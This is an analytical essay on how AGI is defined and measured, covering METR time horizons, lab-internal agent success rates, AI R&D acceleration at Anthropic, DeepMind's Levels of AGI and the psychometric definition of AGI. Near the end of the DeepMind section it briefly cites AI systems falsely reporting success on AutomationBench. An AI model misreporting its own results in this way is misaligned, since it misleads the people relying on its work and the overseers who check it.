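Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had already proposed measuring AGI against people with limited time in 2023. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts given time t for the task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, spot ungrammatical sentences and know what happens when somebody pushes a string. A one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because most longer projects break down into shorter parts, as *What is the t-AGI framework?* explains. For teams, a (t,n)-AGI is a system that beats n experts who work together for time t.

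A 16-hour horizon in METR's results doesn't make a model a 16-hour AGI, because METR requires success half the time on mainly software tasks, while Ngo requires a system to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks. The two measures already differed widely in spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes but *What is the t-AGI framework?* described the systems of that time as one-minute AGIs that were only approaching one hour. For Mythos Preview, Marcus suggests a simple counterexample: watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly.

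METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to tasks outside software, including computer use and self-driving. Horizons also grew exponentially in those domains, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same model could have a horizon of days in one line of work and minutes in another.

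In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo also predicted that almost three years later the best humans would still be better at writing novels, sticking to a plan over several days, making scientific breakthroughs (including new theorems) and doing typical manual labour. By late 2026, it is no longer clear that they are better at proving new theorems. Whether they are still better at sticking to a plan over several days depends on how far one trusts the highest estimates of the length of task AI can finish.

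### Where the measurements run out

The first five rows below come from METR's table of January 2026. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
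| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is more reliable because it falls among shorter tasks.

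The rate of growth also depends on the tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, METR calculated a doubling time of 109 days with its old task suite and 89 days with the new one.

A doubling in task length may not represent the same improvement at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to the models of late 2024 look less impressive, but doesn't diminish the gains since then, which lie almost entirely above 30 minutes.

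*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR's new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks, released on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays second-hand figures from a report by The Information: GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the week-long tasks. If it is the usual 50%, GPT-6 Astra can finish software-like tasks at the lower end of Amodei's "weeks" about half the time.

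### Tasks inside the laboratories

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers METR's results close to meaningless, partly because the human sample is small and biased and partly because the tasks are unrealistic. He draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize a mistake. METR has also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Witkin's conclusion goes too far, since a model that finishes a five-hour programming task can do something that a model limited to five-minute tasks cannot. But he is right that the time horizon METR measures differs from the one for real work.

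OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave them. For tasks needing two to four hours of human work, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These self-reported figures put the 50% horizon at roughly two hours, far below the working week that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra.

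Several things could explain the gap. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, but a researcher who knows the code needs less time for the same change. Researchers also give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, which a benchmark's designers would remove. And as models improve, staff may give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses the laboratories' data to argue that forecasters have overestimated both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He puts the 80% horizon at 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tasks and tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

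His finding is compatible with fast growth in the length of task AI can finish at a 50% success rate. A rough check is to treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's curve through both success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
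| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% values lie well outside the two groups of tasks, so they are only rough estimates. Still, agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. To fit Amodei's comparison with a smart employee, an AI would also have to be dependable.

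### Many copies and physical tools

Amodei's forecast of millions of copies is partly about hardware, and he expects computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Current use is far smaller but growing. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. The same article reports that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people, so the extra copies have mainly supplied labour.

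Running more copies of a model doesn't lengthen its time horizon, because METR excludes work that splits easily into independent parts. Copies help when a project can be divided, and Ngo assumed most long projects can be. METR's "several times faster" than humans is probably less than Amodei's factor of 10 to 100.

There is much less evidence on physical tools. METR bases its horizons on software tasks, and the paid-work benchmarks leave out physical work. METR's 2025 study included self-driving, but a driving system operates one kind of machine, while Amodei describes a general model that can operate any equipment a computer controls. None of these results shows whether a 2026 system could run a laboratory for a week.

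### AI systems that do AI research

AI research draws at once on several of the properties Amodei lists, including expert knowledge and the ability to work on long tasks and run as many copies. Using AI for this research could also produce the missing properties sooner through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

METR tested a small part of this work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. People need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster, though METR calls this estimate very uncertain. METR let six models each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus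 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and the six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. So these agents could compete with people on small improvements but not on expensive ones. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

According to Anthropic's own index, which covers the work of a whole company, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean that the company progresses a quarter faster, since people may still hold up the rest.

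Anthropic has a separate threshold for pace, which is met when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's broader estimate of the speed-up is about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded that Anthropic's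 threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed. Her conclusion doesn't prove the August statement wrong, because METR's estimate is for October and includes newer internal models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot check the most important step. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The acceleration is therefore better established than how much AI contributed to it.

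Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but this estimate is compatible with a twofold speed-up overall. If a team does half of its work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed, it finishes everything only about 1.8 times faster.

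The half still left to humans may vary by type of task. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI nevertheless classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety rules.

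## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The Charter and Amodei's essay each set a single threshold. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a scale with five levels. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The idea comes from the standard levels of driving automation, which let people discuss progress in self-driving cars without treating full autonomy as the only milestone.

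### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions and tests, from the Turing Test to OpenAI's Charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should cover what a system can do and leave out how it does it. AGI therefore requires neither consciousness nor human-like thinking.
2. It should require both generality and performance. Against Agüera y Arcas's view that early language models were already AGI, Morris and colleagues object that a model which writes code but often gets it wrong isn't yet good enough.
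3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general, but AGI doesn't need them.
4. It should depend on a system's potential, whether or not anyone deploys it. If a hospital can't use a capable system for legal reasons, the system is no less capable.
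5. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even when a program can't easily score them.
6. It should describe the path to AGI as well as the endpoint.

The fourth principle rules out some evidence that seems relevant to the Charter, such as the slow spread of AI through American firms, which is weak evidence of AI's potential. Legg also distinguished potential from deployment in March 2024, when he expected AGI "soon" but thought practical deployment was "decades away", partly because of cost and immature robotics, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024).

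### Performance and generality

The framework is a grid. Its rows show how well a system performs compared with people, and its columns show whether that performance covers a narrow set of tasks or a wide range. The examples date from September 2023.

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
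| Level 0: No AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| Level 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | Simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Level 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI: not yet achieved |
| Level 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults) | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: not yet achieved |
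| Level 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: not yet achieved |
| Level 5: Superhuman (outperforms 100% of humans) | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso". The general column of Level 5 doubles as their definition of ASI.

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that is everyone literate and fluent in the language, a much weaker group than professional writers. For translating contracts from Japanese, it is a small group, nearly all of whom are good at it. A system at the median of each group would therefore be an ordinary writer but a better translator than almost anyone in the general population. Zvi's complaint that AIs write remarkably badly is compatible with a Competent rating, since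 he presumably compares them with good writers.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

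"Levels of AGI" describes "Competent AGI" as the best match for most earlier ideas of AGI, including co-author Shane Legg's, but it matches the definition in OpenAI's Charter with "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. That seems too strict. On a natural reading, a system that outperforms the typical worker at most jobs would satisfy the Charter's wording, and it would only have to be somewhat better than Competent.

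### Autonomy as a separate scale

The Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", but Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of the grid and rate it on a separate scale, because the people who deploy a system can decide how much autonomy to give it.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A human does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A human controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Competent Narrow AI |
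| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work together as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a human gives guidance or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but not always desirable. A school with an Expert AGI might still have pupils write essays without its help so that they learn.

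A system can also have more autonomy than its performance level would suggest. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers hand whole coding tasks to several agents at once and give guidance when an agent gets stuck. This looks like Level 4 autonomy, but it doesn't make the agents Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues expected general systems to develop unevenly and thought their strengths might justify more autonomy on particular tasks. Running unattended overnight isn't enough for Level 5, which they reserve for systems that stay aligned with people's intentions without continuous oversight and know when to consult a human.

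### How the systems of 2026 compare with skilled people

Placing a system on the grid requires its percentile among skilled people, task by task. Few tests report one, but several comparisons come close.

At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, university teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 within the same time limit, and Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had solved 10. The finalists had qualified through regional contests, so both results are far above the median for student programmers, and OpenAI's justifies at least an Exceptional rating. But that rating applies to short puzzles with exact instructions and automatic checking. A month later, even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed nearly all of its freelance projects,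 some of which also involved programming. The contest conditions also weren't quite equal, since each team shared one computer, while a company can run many attempts in parallel.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge is more impressive but harder to place on DeepMind's levels. Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published it on 20 November 2026, Inc. Russia reports. It had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished independent technical checks a week later, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised it. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi.

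Nobody had done this since Bernhard Riemann stated the problem in 1859, so the pair outperformed all humans on this one task. But to calculate a percentile, the system and people have to attempt the same set of problems, and the system's failures have to be counted. A published proof can't provide that percentile because it was selected for having succeeded. It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to Claude, since Alpoge contributed to the proof.

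Persuasion is a less obvious ability to include, but Morris and colleagues lean towards testing it despite the potential for misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result against champions supports a rating above Competent, and perhaps Exceptional, because champions come from the top of the skilled group. The canvassing result is harder to convert into a percentile, which would require the spread of results among canvassers as well as their mean. If the best canvassers raise four times as much as the average one, a system that triples the average would still raise less than they do.

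AI did worse at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly.

The authors who judged the work knew the questions unusually well, which makes them good at spotting mistakes and a very demanding group to compare the agents with. Many skilled researchers might also have failed to satisfy them. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of these experts on two questions, but not whether they fell short of the median researcher. To find out, the same judges would have to assess attempts by other researchers without knowing who or what had produced them.

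GDPval comes closest to a blind test of that kind. If graders never made mistakes and each task's human product came from a randomly chosen professional, a system's win rate would equal its percentile. Claude Opus 4.1 would then have been just short of Competent on these tasks. Graders do make mistakes, though. Suppose again that they pick the worse product 18% of the time. A system at percentile p would then have a win rate of

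0.82p + 0.18(1 − p)

with p written as a fraction. The thresholds for the framework's levels become:

| Level | True percentile | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50 | 50% |
| Expert | 90 | 76% |
| Exceptional | 99 | 81% |
| Superhuman | 100 | 82% |

A preference test like this can show that a system is better than the median professional, but it can barely separate an Expert system from a Superhuman one. The unconfirmed score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 is above the maximum in the table. Ties may explain this, or graders may make fewer mistakes when one product is clearly better. If the score is right, GPT-5.5 is probably at least Competent at well-specified digital work. Its level under the framework might be higher, because GDPval's experienced professionals were probably better than the median adult with the relevant skill.

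The evidence on metacognitive tasks is weaker and less favourable. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, named continual learning as an unsolved problem in April 2026. Today's models don't automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new. A person who has learned a firm's filing system still remembers it days later, but a model has to look it up again in its notes. Hassabis also listed memory lapses in long tasks and basic logical errors.

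The false reports of success on AutomationBench also count against these models, because a system that doesn't detect its failures can't determine when to ask for help.

The frontier systems of 2026 are well above Emerging in programming, mathematics and persuasion, and probably at least Competent at much of the desk work that comes with complete instructions. Competent AGI is a reasonable rating if the task list is drawn from such work, but much less reasonable if a general system must also learn on the job and recognise its own failures. Expert AGI would require reaching the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and the failed research projects and office tasks are evidence against that rating.

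### No task list and no rule for "most"

The framework can't settle this disagreement, because Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark. They leave open which tasks it should include, what share of them a system must pass and whether any, such as the metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. Their provisional answers about the required share differ. They first say that passing "the majority" of a benchmark at a given level is enough for practical purposes, but shortly afterwards they expect the share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%.

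A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these choices. Testers give a system 40 technical tasks, such as writing proofs and programs, and 60 other cognitive tasks, such as teaching, negotiating and planning an event.

| Task list | Competent or better | Expert or better | Exceptional or better | Level if "most" means over half | Level if "most" means 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 technical tasks | 95% | 75% | 43% | Expert | Competent |
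| 60 other tasks | 45% | 17% | 5% | Emerging | Emerging |
| All 100 tasks | 65% | 40% | 20% | Competent | Emerging |

When all 100 tasks are counted, the system is a Competent AGI if that level requires success on more than half of them, but an Emerging AGI if it requires 90%. A developer who tests mainly technical work could honestly report a higher level than a rival who tests mainly work with people.

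Legg's comments show how loosely people can apply the levels. In March 2024, six months after he and his co-authors had classified the leading chatbots as Emerging AGI, ITPro Today reported that he placed the models of the time at Level 3, Expert, while still calling them narrow. The article paraphrases him, so he may have meant only that they were expert at some tasks. The same model can be both Emerging AGI and Expert at narrow tasks, but these ratings are in different cells of the grid.

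Morris and colleagues also ask whether the people an AI system is compared with should be allowed to use AI tools. For a self-driving car, they think the fairest comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. This reasoning is harder to apply to general systems. An accountant who may use the model under test can submit its answer unchanged whenever she has nothing to add, so she will rarely do worse than the model, and the model can hardly reach the 50th percentile however good it becomes. But if accountants are tested without AI tools, the baseline reflects a way of working that fewer of them use each year.

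It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. Testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks until the remaining failures are too obscure to matter. Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy of cognitive faculties is a step towards a task list.

### Generality in five steps

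The performance axis has five levels above zero, but the generality axis has only two values, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Google DeepMind's Iason Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that generality comes in degrees. They want to forecast an AI agent's effects on society, which depend partly on how general the agent is. An agent that works in one field is unlikely to disrupt several sectors at once, whereas a more general one might.

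Their scale starts at G.0, for a system with no ability in any domain, and has five steps above it:

| Step | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving cars |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
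| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

The objection is a fair criticism of the grid, but less so of the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, which is a matter of degree, but they don't record the degree in the grid. AlphaGo, which could play one board game, is therefore in the same column as a self-driving car, which has to handle junctions, cyclists and roadworks.

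The five steps place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more capable and could operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture the difference on three other scales, for autonomy, the complexity of an agent's goals and its power to affect its surroundings, but none of these compares the agent with people. Domains are also no easier to count than tasks. To "successfully operate" in a domain could mean matching a beginner or a specialist, so whether a 2026 system has reached G.4 depends on a standard that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't set.

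The two frameworks would work better together. Testers could count the domains a system covers at each level of performance. They might find that a frontier system is Expert in several domains and Competent in a small majority, and they could report both results instead of a single label.

### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that how to measure progress towards AGI concretely is "a hard question". He has since simplified his terms to a scale that runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence, which he described in an interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry (summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including rare achievements such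 as a new scientific theory or a symphony.

For minimal AGI, Legg proposes a test in two stages. The system must first pass a suite of all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and must find none. The test requires a lower level of performance than Competent AGI, because it compares the system with typical people rather than skilled ones. It is stricter about breadth, since the system fails if it can't do a single ordinary task. The systems of 2026 would almost certainly fail the second stage quickly, because they still fail at routine office tasks and a dedicated team would find many more weaknesses.

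Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, but AI systems have contributed to work at the limits of human ability before mastering everything that most people can do. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the kind of achievement he assigned to full AGI. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity, developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still debating it, but if it holds up, it is the same kind of achievement.

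In the Fry interview, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that forecast and called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he had raised the probability to 65% by the end of November.

Inc. Russia reports the revised forecast as one for "AGI", without specifying "minimal" or "full". It almost certainly means minimal AGI, because it gives his earlier figure as 50%, which matches the forecast for minimal AGI he had reaffirmed two months before. The deadline is also ambiguous. The Russian phrase literally means "before 2028", which would leave little more than a year, while the English reports say "by 2028", which some readers would take to include 2028.

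Inc. Russia links the change to the scientific results of late November but does not quote Legg's reasons. If those results did persuade him, they are indirect evidence for minimal AGI. Helping to prove a famous conjecture shows that a system can reason at great length, but to pass Legg's test it would also have to do everything an ordinary person does at a desk in a typical week.

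## The psychometric definition of AGI and its scores

Legg's test for minimal AGI would need a complete suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, because an intelligence test has to cover the main abilities of the human mind in a few hours. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses their results to define AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, had 32 co-authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the definition.

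The system has to match one well-educated person, so it doesn't need the combined knowledge of a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer. Physical skills and economic value don't count. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The definition doesn't require autonomy, although OpenAI's Charter does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises it for not specifying whether a system can qualify if it shows its abilities only when prompted.

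A system counts as AGI if it scores 100%, which is stricter than the definition's wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a person who has mastered every area tested, not just someone with a degree. Full marks require multivariable calculus, competition algebra and a score in the top tenth of the population on a reasoning test, so most graduates would lose points somewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report what a sample of well-educated adults would score overall, so there is no human baseline for the total.

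### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

The definition follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which relies mainly on factor analysis. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another, but may be less good at rotating shapes mentally. Factor analysis takes many people's scores on many different tests and groups the tests whose scores rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying ability.

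CHC theory arranges these abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now follow this structure. One of McGrew's lists, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the bodily ones and arrange the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each. (Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties, from Burnell and colleagues, are a separate list.)

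| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit alone can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
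| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.

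### From a human test to an AI test

On-the-spot reasoning includes induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples. Psychologists often measure it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and chooses the piece that completes it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two sets of these puzzles and keep them private. They give the AI each puzzle once as a picture and once in words.

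The AI then gets no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th, and two from the 90th. The pictures and the descriptions count separately, so induction is worth four points, of which GPT-5 got two. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, and Laura Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that models do worse than most people on the pictures. The top models do 15 to 40 points better on the descriptions and beat most people, so both of GPT-5's points probably come from the descriptions.

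Another part of reasoning is adaptation, which the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures. The player sorts cards by an unstated rule, guided only by feedback on whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. An AI earns one point if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total, and GPT-5 did not earn it.

One of the working memory tests is the dual n-back. The player follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time, and reports whenever an item in either stream matches the one two steps before it. An AI that gets at least 85% right earns one point.

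For other abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues use existing AI benchmarks or write their own tasks. Some of these tests have no close human equivalent. For example, an AI gets a point for generating a short realistic video, which a person can't do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difference but treat image and video generation as evidence of imagination.

The framework is a list of tasks that anyone can use to grade a system by hand. It can therefore incorporate better tests as they appear, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

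### What the points can and can't show

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. A third of that gain came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Reasoning added seven points and mathematics six. The scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change.

A score can also stay the same while an ability improves, because many tests have a pass mark. To earn the points for visual reasoning, a system needs more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-4o got 43.8% on part of SPACE, GPT-5 got 70.8% and people average 88.9%. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people but still got zero for visual reasoning. Hallucinations, where a model states something false as fact, are scored in the same way. To earn the points, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5%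 of questions in a test called SimpleQA. GPT-5 did so on more than 30% and got zero, but it would also have got zero at 6%.

These thresholds make it risky to estimate a newer model's total from its other benchmark results. No official total appears to exist for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any other frontier system of 2026. In August 2026, the project page that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues maintain for *A Definition of AGI* listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relies on their published scores.

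### The zero for long-term memory storage

GPT-5 got no points for long-term memory storage because it couldn't learn something in one session and still know it in the next. In a typical test, the AI reads a new 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then has to explain the plot and the characters' motives. Other tests ask it to match voices to names, use a cipher it has learned, or reproduce a limerick word for word. In one of the week-long tests, a user mentions a preference for the Oxford comma, and the AI has to keep using it without a reminder. The questions always come in a new session, with external tools switched off.

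People would also lose points on these memory tests. One test requires the AI to recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours, and few adults could do that after seeing the list once. But nearly all adults would remember something from two days earlier, while GPT-5 earned no points.

Developers have two common ways around this lack of memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues call both "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. One is a very long context window, the amount of text and other input a model can take into account at once, which they class as working memory. Filling a long window takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and the approach doesn't scale to weeks of experience. A person who read for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute would read 480,000 words in two days and about 1.7 million in a week. A window of a million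 tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, could hold two days of that reading but not a week, and video would fill it much sooner.

The other workaround is retrieval, where software searches a database and adds what it finds to the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues object that retrieval makes up for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, and hides the model's lack of lasting memory of its own experiences.

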